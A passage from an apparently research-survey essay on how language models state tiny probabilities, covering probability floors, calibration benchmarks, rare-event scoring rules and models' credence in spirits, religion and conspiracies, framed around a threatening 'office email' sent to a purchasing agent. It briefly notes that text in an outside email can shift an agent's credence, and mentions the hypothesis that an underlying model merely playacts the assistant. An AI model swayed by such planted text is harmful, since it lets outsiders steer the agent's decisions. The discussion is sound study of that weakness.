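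*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also tested how much detail models lose when they turn a probability into words and back. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. From 26 starting numbers, each model returned between 8 and 23 different numbers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each returned nine. The average gap between the starting and returned numbers ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B.

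This suggests one way a floor could arise in a model that reasons before it answers. The model could conclude in its reasoning that the email's threat is "extremely unlikely" and then convert that phrase into a percentage. Because the phrase can describe both one in a thousand and one in a billion, the model may report the same number for either.

Repeating a question may not reveal that a model's answers are miscalibrated. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated forecasts by choosing from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but they didn't reliably choose phrases expressing higher likelihood for more probable outcomes, even when given the exact likelihood. The lowest likelihood tested was 5 percent, so the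 study doesn't show how the models would describe rarer events.

### Two mechanisms that would produce a floor

Two psychological theories of human judgment would explain a floor on reported probabilities. In both, a person estimates a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting how often the event happens.

In the Bayesian sampler, the person combines this count with a prior expectation that favours the middle of the scale. If the event happens in k of N cases, the estimate is

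(k + b) / (N + 2b)

where b sets the strength of the prior. With b = 1, the prior works like two extra cases, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Someone who imagines ten cases and finds no hits would therefore estimate 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The estimate can never be lower than b/(N + 2b). With b = 1, reaching 1 percent takes 98 cases without a hit, and reaching one in a billion takes almost a billion.

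In the noise model, there is no prior, but the person misreads each case with probability d. If the event's underlying probability is p, a case counts as a hit either because it is one and the person reads it correctly, or because it isn't one and the person misreads it. The average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

When p is 0, this equals d. If d is 5 percent, a claim with an underlying probability of one in a billion gets an average estimate of just over 5 percent, practically the same as an impossible claim gets.

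The two mechanisms give identical averages when d = b/(N + 2b), so only individual answers can distinguish them. With N = 10 and b = 1, the Bayesian sampler gives 8.3 percent every time for an impossible event. The matching noise model also averages 8.3 percent, but the chance that it misreads none of the ten cases is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42 percent, and its estimate is then exactly 0. An average above zero therefore doesn't establish a floor, because it could come from a model that often answers 0 and occasionally answers 10 or 20 percent.

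In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths ran an early test of these ideas on language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, which much stronger models have since replaced. For 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, the models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other.

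The method relies on sums that must equal zero if the estimates obey the rules of probability. For example:

P(rainy) + P(cold and not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

Suppose the underlying probabilities are 30, 20 and 50 percent. The Bayesian sampler with N = 10 and b = 1 turns them into average estimates of 33.3, 25 and 50 percent. The first two minus the third is now 8.3 percent instead of zero, which equals the floor. In principle, one can therefore estimate a floor by asking about ordinary weather rather than rare events.

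All four models showed the pattern that both theories predict. Their sums were further from zero when the formula had more plus signs than minus signs, and the larger models made smaller errors. Their repeated answers also varied most when the average was near the middle of the scale, as people's answers do. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledged that the results didn't distinguish between the two theories. They preferred the Bayesian sampler because other researchers had argued that next-word prediction involves an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

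The 2026 results do not fit well with a large floor of this kind. Both mechanisms pull estimates towards 50 percent, yet the reasoning models that Kamath and colleagues tested gave middling ratings less often than people did. The Bayesian sampler can produce an estimate of 5 percent or less only if N is at least 18 times b, and one that rounds to 0 on a scale of whole percentages only if N is more than 198 times b.

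The variation between gpt-6.1-sol's repeated answers also suggests a much larger N and a much lower floor. With N = 10 and b = 1, the sampler's answers about an event with an even chance would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. When Jhang repeated some questions, gpt-6.1-sol's two answers differed by only 2.3 points on average. The comparison is rough, because extreme answers vary less under the theory. For Qwen3-8B the average difference was 9.6 points, so a single low number from a model that small is weak evidence.

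None of this rules out a floor of 0.1%, which would still be a million times larger than one in a billion. The 2026 studies also did not directly test the two theories, and their models differ from the 2024 ones in size and training.

### When is a floor reasonable?

A floor may look like a plain error, but there is a respectable argument for something similar. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with scientific reports that give tiny probabilities to catastrophes, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. They pointed out that such a report really gives the probability of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

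P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The reader's probability should be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. By the same formula, an argument that something is impossible doesn't justify a credence of 0, because the second term remains even if P(X | A) is 0.

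One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a dose error, even though a patient's life could depend on the calculation. An argument can fail in its background theory, in how it applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations, and each adds to the chance of a flaw.

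When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, allowing for error in the argument will nearly always raise the estimate, because there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above it. For moderate probabilities, extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimate as raise it.

The argument gives good reason to distrust both exact zeros and confident estimates of one in a quadrillion. It doesn't justify a single floor for every claim, because both parts of the added term, P(X | not A) and P(not A), vary from case to case. Ord and colleagues say that one has to estimate each argument's reliability separately, and that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe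 falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion.

The office email shows how much P(X | not A) can vary. Let A be the case from physics and experience that nobody has powers from outside our universe, and suppose again that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. A flaw in our physics wouldn't make it likely that this particular sender has such powers, can reach a trillion people and wants five dollars by midnight. If the chance of all that is one in a trillion even when A is flawed, the added term is 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹², or one in a quadrillion. Using the accelerator example's factor of one in a thousand instead would make it one in a million. One in a trillion is only an illustration, and a reader could reasonably choose another figure, but doubting physics doesn't commit anyone to a credence of one in a million in the email.

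A uniform floor also fails when too many claims are mutually exclusive. Suppose a thousand people each write to the agent and claim to be the *only* person with such powers. At most one of them can be right, so the agent's credences in their claims can't add up to more than 1, but a floor of 1 percent would make them add up to at least 10. In general, a floor of f can't hold for more than 1/f mutually exclusive claims. Even if the floor were one in a billion, a program could generate more rival claims than that limit allows by changing one number in the email.

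## Are models calibrated on rare events that can be checked?

We have no record for checking the probability a model gives to a claim of magical powers. Forecasts about elections, storms and share prices are easier to check, because the outcomes eventually become known. If a model is calibrated on unlikely events of this kind, that is some reason to trust the other low probabilities it gives.

Calibration on rare events is hard to check because it takes many questions to observe even a few events. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 questions about independent events that each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. On average one event will happen, but the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If zero, one or two events happen, the researcher can hardly distinguish a model that answers 1 in 1,000 from one that answers 1 in 3,000. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent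 takes about 25 events, which requires about 25,000 questions at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 25 million at a rate of 1 in a million.

Forecasting benchmarks are far smaller, and most of their questions aren't about rare events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and 40 percent of those questions resolved yes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and its baseline scores imply that about 31 percent of the later questions resolved yes.

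Answer keys also contain errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5 percent when an automated search tool decided how questions had turned out. Random errors in 1 percent of answers would have the same effect as the misread cases in the noise model of probability floors. A one-in-a-million event would seem to happen about 1 percent of the time, so a model would score better by reporting 1 percent than by reporting the true probability. Training a model on such scores would teach it a probability floor.

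### What the usual scores reward

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. For a forecast probability p, the Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, measured in nats, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probability. They differ in how heavily they penalise reporting a wrong probability.

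Suppose a model reports a 1 percent chance of an event whose true probability is one in a million. The error adds (0.01 − 0.000001)², or about 0.0001, to the expected Brier score, about as much as reporting 51 percent for a fair coin. It adds about 0.01 nats to the expected logarithmic score. If someone multiplies the forecast by a large payoff, the expected value comes out 10,000 times too high. Li and colleagues found a Brier score difference of 0.009 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, which is 90 times the amount this error adds, and even with 1,501 questions the 95 percent interval ran from 0.001 to 0.017.

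Paleka and colleagues show how this distorts a ranking. Their hypothetical benchmark has 50 questions with a 50 percent base rate and 50 with a 5 percent base rate. A forecaster who predicts the 5 percent questions perfectly but knows nothing about the 50 percent questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). A forecaster who knows nothing about the 5 percent questions but is moderately good at the 50 percent questions gets a better score, about 0.1.

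Calibration has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows. In another of their examples, a conclave has 100 cardinals and a forecaster gives each a 1 percent chance of becoming pope. One of the 100 is elected, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10 percent forecasts came true, but her forecasts are more useful. The logarithmic score does favor her, with a total penalty of about 3.2 nats over the 100 questions, compared with 5.6 for the uninformed forecaster.

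A floor as high as 1 percent would be fairly easy to detect. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of sampling, 300 very unlikely events that all fail to happen would be enough. Detecting a floor of one in 100,000 the same way would take about 300,000 such events and an answer key with almost no mistakes.

### A score for very small probabilities

In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposed a score designed for this range, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the loss is

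∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The integral runs from the truth to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth along the way, giving more weight to points closer to zero. The parameter α sets how much more. At α = 0, the loss is squared error times a constant. At about α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high gets the same loss as one ten times too low, and larger values of α penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is exactly 0, where the logarithmic score can be infinite.

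The researchers multiply each loss by q^(α − 2) before averaging over many events. An estimate that is wrong by a given factor then gets about the same loss for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the loss for an estimate that is m times too high or too low is 2√m + 2/√m − 4. The table compares this loss with the expected extra penalty under the two usual scores.

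| True probability | Reported probability | Error in expected value | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) | Rare-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1.02 times too high | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10,000 times too high | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 196 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 10,000 times too low | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 196 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times too high | 0.00000000008 | 0.000007 | 3.0 |

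The score was designed to grade methods of estimating how often a small model outputs a rare token, not to grade beliefs about the world. Calculating the multiplier requires the true probability q, but the outcome of a forecasting question is only a yes or a no. The score would suit questions whose probabilities can be calculated from their rules, such as those about lotteries and card draws.

Choosing α requires judging whether underestimates or overestimates matter more, and the choice can change which method scores best. In the researchers' own tests, their new estimation method often beat the best competing method when the score weighted both errors equally. A competing method that tended to overestimate could come out ahead when the score penalized underestimates heavily.

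### The lowest bins

The usual way to check calibration is to sort forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10 percent, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Nel published these figures for five models, on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 made 36 forecasts in the lowest bin, averaging 5.4 percent, so about two of the events should have happened. Seven did, or 19.4 percent. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see seven or more less than 1 percent of the time. In the next bin, 32 forecasts averaged 15.1 percent and six events happened, or 18.8 percent.

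Claude was too sure that unlikely things wouldn't happen, while a floor would produce the opposite error. But 36 questions is a small sample, and an average of 5.4 percent is much higher than the probability of an extraordinary claim.

The low bins for the other four models are hard to use. Nel's prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave only one number below 50 percent. If its numbers were the probability of yes, it would have favoured yes on almost every question and been right on about 40 percent of them, but Nel reports that it was right on 65 percent. It probably gave its confidence in the answer it chose. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration worse is based on the same numbers, so the evidence for it is weak too.

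Li and colleagues had ten times as many questions, but their results combine forecasts of all probabilities. They gave four Claude models and two older Qwen models only the questions. On events after mid-2025, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for a forecaster who always predicts the overall rate of yes answers. For Opus, the part of the score that measures miscalibration was 0.012. This is an average squared gap, so its forecasts typically differed from the observed frequency by about 11 percentage points. That is far larger than the difference between 1 percent and one in a million, and the average doesn't show at which probabilities the model went wrong.

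Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), is probably the benchmark with the largest number of unlikely outcomes. It has 72,136 yes-or-no markets grouped under 1,367 events, or about 53 per event. A question such as who will win a championship produces one market for each team, and most of those must resolve no. Yang and colleagues report small calibration errors for many models. But the models saw current market prices along with the news, so a model could give accurate low probabilities by copying the prices. Also, 53 markets on one event provide much less evidence than 53 separate events.

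A model that copies market prices also copies their errors. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50 percent, so unlikely political outcomes happened less often than their prices implied. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) includes a case study of 178 Polymarket markets and concludes that this is too few to establish a bias. Contracts priced between 20 and 30 percent came true only 12 percent of the time, but there were only 33 of them, and the deviation of 1.7 standard errors was the largest of ten bins. The lowest bin deviated in the other direction.

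### Do more capable models do better in the tail?

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that whether models appear calibrated on rare events can depend on how their forecasts are scored. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many standard benchmarks. One set of questions came from simulated games of Freeciv, in which players build competing empires. Each model read a report on the state of a game and forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury at several later turns. It gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each quantity. For other questions, the models gave the probability that an event would happen.

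The percentile forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Suppose an outbreak ends with 100 cases. Two forecasters each gave a 90 percent chance of 100 cases, but one put the remaining 10 percent on 1,000 cases and the other put it on a million. Both forecasts imply a 10 percent chance of more than 500 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 at that threshold. The first forecaster gets that 0.01 at every threshold from 100 to 1,000, and the second gets it at every threshold from 100 to a million, so their continuous scores are 0.01 × 900 = 9 and 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000.

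At the shortest horizon in the game, more capable models tended to have better continuous scores (rank correlation +0.67), but at the longest they tended to have worse ones (−0.42). On the yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models tended to do better (+0.45). To rule out an effect of question format, Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts for the four quantities most prone to collapse into probabilities of exceeding a single threshold. For the same forecasts, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the continuous score.

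The cause seems to be fast growth that is later interrupted. In 50 simulated epidemics, the models were given 60 days of rising cases and forecast up to 210 days ahead, past a public health intervention they weren't told about. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When growth was linear and then crashed, more capable models did better (+0.61). On real measles records from 1928 to 1962, they did better at two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). More capable models still had better Brier scores at every threshold the researchers tried.

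More capable models tended to be better calibrated by one measure, which qualifies the study's subtitle that they "make worse forecasts when it matters most". If a model is calibrated, 90 percent of outcomes fall below its 90th percentile. Only 61 percent did at the longest horizon in the game, and only 21 percent did for measles at 16 weeks, but more capable models tended to come closer to 90 percent. They did worse on the continuous score because they moved the upper end of their forecasts so high that the misses were enormous when growth stopped. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its medians were about seven million times too high.

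The most extreme percentile in the study was the 90th, which leaves a 1-in-10 chance of a higher value. That is 100,000 times as likely as a one-in-a-million event. The study is still relevant because its continuous score, like an expected-value calculation, depends on the size of an unlikely outcome as well as its probability. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions can therefore favour a model whose forecasts would lead to terrible decisions when the stakes have no upper limit.

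### Recalibration and reasoning

If a model's forecasts are consistently wrong in the same way, we can use past outcomes to correct them. The simplest method replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. With Nel's figures, this would change Claude's 5.4 percent to 19.4 percent. It would also change a forecast of one in a billion to 19.4 percent, because that forecast falls in the same bin. If no event in the bin had happened, every forecast there would become 0.

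A smoother method multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by one constant and adds another, with both chosen to fit past outcomes. Suppose the best fit on ordinary questions is to halve the log-odds, which turns 10 percent into 25 percent. The same rule would turn one in a million into about one in a thousand, while a multiplier of 1.2 would turn it into about one in 16 million. Because no question in the data was anywhere near that unlikely, the corrected number would depend almost entirely on how the formula extrapolates.

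Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to correct another model's forecasts. Given a question and a forecast, it returns a distribution over the event's probability. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, and tested it on 1,614 later ones. Its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from older correction methods. But the human forecasts, from Metaculus, were grouped into 100 bins, each one percentage point wide, so the corrector can't learn from them the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion. *CHAIN* (2026), a different method for improving forecasts, was evaluated with even coarser bins, ten in total. It reduced the largest calibration gap in any bin, averaged over eight datasets and three models.

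There is little evidence that reasoning helps. Merrill and colleagues reran three of their strongest models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series each. At 16 weeks, average errors were roughly 520 to 628, and the changes ranged from a rise of 4 to a fall of 22. At 20 weeks, errors changed by no more than 6 in either direction. Reasoning helped GPT-5.1 more at 8 and 12 weeks. Telling the models what they were forecasting had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak reversed the disadvantage of capable models, but naming the inflation episodes had no effect, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks.

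### From known rates to claims without one

Researchers can get around the shortage of outcomes by testing models on accidents, causes of death and natural disasters. A mortality table counts deaths in a whole population, so researchers can compare a model's estimate with a measured rate instead of waiting to see whether a single event happens. They could then test estimates of rates of one in a million a year, and the rare-probability score would apply. A good result might only show that the model had memorized a published figure, so the test should include combinations that no table lists, such as the chance that two unrelated accidents happen to the same person.

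Good calibration on common events doesn't guarantee good calibration on rare ones. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied statistical models of British wind speeds, not language models. None of the three kinds of model they tested, from simple to highly flexible, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Penalising errors in the tail during training improved those forecasts but made the overall forecasts worse.

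Good calibration on accidents and storms would not show that a model can judge the office email correctly. A model can estimate the chance of a rare accident by starting from a count of similar cases and adjusting it. For the email, it first has to decide which cases are similar. These could be threatening emails, claims of supernatural power, or events that would overturn physics. None of these groups includes a confirmed case of someone with powers from outside our universe.

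A record with no confirmed cases gives only an upper limit on the rate. If people had investigated a million such threats and found them all empty, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about three in a million. For a threat to a trillion lives, that limit still allows three million expected deaths. To justify a lower credence, the model would need an argument about how the world works. No benchmark of resolved questions tests whether it can judge how much such an argument should lower its credence.

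## How much credence do models give to supernatural and conspiratorial claims?

Researchers have asked models whether spirits send fevers, whether God answers prayer, and whether secret groups steer events. Like the office email, these claims have no record of confirmed cases, so nobody can score the answers against outcomes. The answers do show what probabilities models state and how easily those probabilities change.

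### Spirits in an invented village

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models what causes the troubles of a fictional farming village called Harrow. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Every prompt in the main test included a 20-week log in which two villagers, Oren and Teo, each made one yes-or-no forecast about the river each week, such as whether it would rise above a stone marker. One of them was right 18 times and the other 10 times, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average.

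The models then rated how likely explanations of eight village events were to be true, from 0 ("certainly false") to 100 ("certainly true"). Each event had a natural explanation and a spiritual one. For example, either the summer fever starts in the goat pens or the spirits of the burial ground send it, and the Hale family's hens stopped laying either because a fox visits at night or because the spirit of the old henwife unsettles them. In separate prompts, the better forecaster, the worse one, or nobody endorsed each explanation.

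When nobody endorsed them, the spiritual explanations got average ratings between 0.0 and 7.0. Guan had planned to drop any pair in which either explanation had an initial rating below 20, but this would have removed the spiritual claims the study was about.

The table shows these ratings and the effect of the forecasters' records. That effect is the rating when the better forecaster endorses a claim minus the rating when the worse one does. The last three columns come from a second version of the test, in which the model answered as a resident of a village where people believe in spirits.

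| Model | Spiritual claims, no endorser | Effect of record, natural | Effect of record, spiritual | As resident: spiritual claims, no endorser | As resident: effect, natural | As resident: effect, spiritual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
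| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

In five models, the record changed credence in natural explanations by 18 to 30 points and in spiritual ones by −0.1 to 5.8 points. Llama used the record almost only for new river forecasts.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose the better forecaster's endorsement multiplies the odds of a claim by 2.7 compared with the worse forecaster's. A natural claim at 40 percent would rise to 64 percent, while a claim at 3.7 percent would rise to only 9.4 percent. A claim at one in a billion would rise to 2.7 in a billion, too small a change to show on this scale. Haiku's average rating for spiritual claims was 3.7, but its measured gain was only 0.3 points, so it seems to have given the forecasters' records less weight for these claims, provided that its ratings reflect its credence.

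Guan repeated the comparison in log-odds and again found a larger effect on natural claims in all six models. But this calculation first raised every rating below 2 percent to 2 percent. That removed any changes below that level, so the result is inconclusive for Qwen and Llama.

The resident version is a better check for a floor effect, where ratings are too close to the bottom of the scale to show a difference. A model can show a floor effect without having a probability floor. Guan told the models that they were lifelong residents of Harrow, where it is common knowledge that spirits live in places such as the river, the mill and the burial ground. Ratings of the spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63, which left plenty of room for a difference to show. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the record still added 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims and 25 to 26 to natural ones. DeepSeek showed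 a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen's gap disappeared, so a floor effect could explain its earlier result.

It's reasonable to discount the record this way, because skill at predicting a river is little evidence that someone knows what the dead are doing. Sonnet's answers fit this reading especially well. In the resident version, the better forecaster's record raised Sonnet's credence in spiritual claims by 2.0 points when he explained that he read a marked post in the water, and by 20.8 points when he said that the river spirit showed him what would happen. The larger increase makes sense, because he would be a better source on spirits if one really did tell him about the river. No other model showed a clear effect of this kind, and Guan collected only one response per prompt in this version.

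In the main version, crediting the river spirit reduced the effect of the forecaster's record on natural claims by about 5 to 18 points in every model and barely increased it on spiritual claims. For Haiku and Qwen, claiming an "intuitive sense" of the river reduced the effect about as much, so those two models may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method rather than to the spirit.

The same sentence about the river spirit also raised some models' ratings of spiritual claims that nobody had endorsed. Llama's average rose from 0.3 to 21.2 and DeepSeek's from 7.0 to 29.8, but Qwen's stayed near zero. Some increase is defensible, because a guesser would get 18 or more of 20 forecasts right only about once in 5,000 tries, and a man with that record crediting a spirit is weak evidence for the spirit. But the odds implied by Llama's average rose about 90-fold, which is a lot for one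 villager's unsupported remark.

### Credence in a role

Changing the role had an even larger effect. It multiplied Sonnet's odds for the spiritual claims by about 16 and Llama's by about 560. Qwen went from 0.0 to 26.1. If its zeros were real credences, no evidence could have raised them under Bayes' rule.

The resident prompt states that Harrow has spirits, so a model may be giving a conditional probability, the chance that a spirit cracked the mill wall if the mill has a spirit. If so, 26 to 63 is a sensible range, and the model's credence in real spirits need not have changed. But the prompt also tells the model to answer as a believer, so the number may instead be a guess at what a villager would say, rather than the model's own credence. Guan acknowledges that the prompt mixes the two. A prompt that made the spirits real but left the model an outsider would help to separate them.

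Another of Guan's experiments suggests that models imitate believers. It used data from an earlier study in which about a thousand people reported religious and scientific beliefs and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7. The models' average confidence in the religious beliefs was between 2.10 and 3.38 when they gave their own view, and between 5.08 and 5.49 when they answered as the participants, whose own average was 5.39. The prompts described the person and the belief but did not say that the belief was true.

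The models imitated the participants well until new information arrived. When participants imagined that a trusted expert who shared their belief had called the reason behind it "a mystery", their confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on average. When models answered as the same people, the change was between −0.25 and +0.09. On scientific beliefs, the models lost about as much confidence as people did, or more. So a model can copy how confident a believer is without copying how that confidence responds to an argument, and the response matters more for predicting how the model would react to what a mugger says next.

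The Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises, is one account of these shifts. On this account, training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The rating of 3.7 for Harrow's spirits would then belong to the assistant, and the 29.3 to the villager. A hypothesis at the other end of the range of views is that the underlying model has agency of its own and only playacts the assistant. The assistant's rating might then be a poor guide to what the underlying model is trying to do.

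Keeling and Street would question whether there is a credence behind either number. They allow that credences might be the best explanation of some things models can do, such as reasoning about space, but think that statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. A number that changes with the role fits their doubts but doesn't confirm them, since a model could keep the same credence while speaking for a character, as an actor can. Smolin and Wilder offer a more practical test. In the best models they studied, a single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many answers. Before using Harrow's ratings in the same way, researchers would need to check whether a number that a model states in one role predicts its choices in another.

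For the office agent, the relevant credence is the one it gives as a purchasing assistant. An outside email can't normally change the agent's standing instructions, but it can add a sentence about spirits to what the agent reads. In Harrow, one such sentence moved Llama's credence by 21 points.

### God, miracles, aliens and simulations

Guan also asked the five models other than Sonnet about six religious claims about the real world: that God answers prayer, that the soul leaves the body after death, that divine intervention sometimes causes events, that some form of life continues after death, that God created the universe, and that there is a heaven. The average ratings were 27 for Qwen, 29 for Llama, 36 for Haiku and GPT-5, and 45 for DeepSeek. Ratings for six scientific claims, such as that the moon causes tides, averaged between 82 and 89.

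These ratings are far higher than those for Harrow's spirits. Qwen gave 27 to religion and 0.0 to the village ghosts. Some gap makes sense, because the village claims are so specific. The henwife's spirit can be the reason the hens stopped laying only if spirits exist, hers is one of them, and the cause wasn't a fox or illness. The claim that divine intervention *sometimes* causes events would be true if it had happened once in history, so it is at least as probable as any particular divine miracle. Billions of people also believe in God and an afterlife, and a model might count that as evidence.

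DeepSeek's ratings were less stable than those of Haiku, Qwen and Llama. Changing which river forecaster endorsed the religious claims moved DeepSeek's ratings by 31.5 points, but moved the others' by at most 4.4. DeepSeek therefore rated religious claims, such as the existence of heaven, much higher on average when the forecaster had a good record on the depth of a ford. Guan again collected one response per prompt, and an average over six claims can't show whether a model rates claims about prayer differently from claims about the afterlife.

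Two polls by the AI vendor Opper give numbers for newer models, but these are only suggestive. In Opper's *How would you conclude the possibility of the existance of the supernatural*, four models each voted once for 99, 70, 30 or 1 percent. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 chose 30 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1 percent. The options could produce this split even among models with the same credence, because 10 percent, for example, is closer to 1 percent in percentage points but closer to 30 percent in log-odds. Grok explained its vote by citing a "small but non-zero possibility", which does not fit 30 percent well. Gemini said its 1 percent left a "microscopic margin for unknowns". If these explanations are reliable, both models might have chosen lower numbers on a finer scale.

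Opper's *What is the probability of gods* let four models answer freely. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 declined to give a number. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability of some kind of god-like entity at 10 to 20 percent in its short answer and 15 to 25 percent in its longer explanation. It gave a personal, intervening god 5 to 10 percent and the god of any one religion well under 5 percent. These estimates are coherent in that narrower claims got lower numbers, but the two different ranges for the broadest claim show that a single answer is only a rough estimate.

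The simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computer program run by someone else, is closer to Yudkowsky's mugger than any of these claims are. GPT-5.5's answer included "simulation-like creators" as one possible meaning of "gods" but gave no probability for them. The nearest evidence on alien visits comes from a survey of conspiracy beliefs, and it isn't a probability either.

### Conspiracies and coincidences

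*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) tested four open models on 126 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking. The models were Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without its safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B. Each model rated its agreement with the statements from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens. It was neutral or lower for statements about secret groups in power and about distrust of science.

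Agreement with the general statements is not necessarily alarming. One of them, that many very important things happen which the public never hears about, is hardly extraordinary, since governments keep secrets. People in an earlier study agreed with it slightly more than the models did (4.10 against 3.9). The models looked more conspiratorial than people on a different statement, that events which seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities (3.8 against 2.88).

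A rating on an agreement scale is not a probability. Mapping the 1–5 scale evenly onto 0 to 100 percent would turn the score of 2.2 for the UFO claims into a 30 percent chance, but a model could also answer "disagree" to a claim to which it assigned a one-in-a-million chance. An average of 2.2 could also come from accepting a few statements and rejecting the rest. The ratings may not even reflect the models' own opinions, because Corso and colleagues describe their method as having a model predict how an individual would respond.

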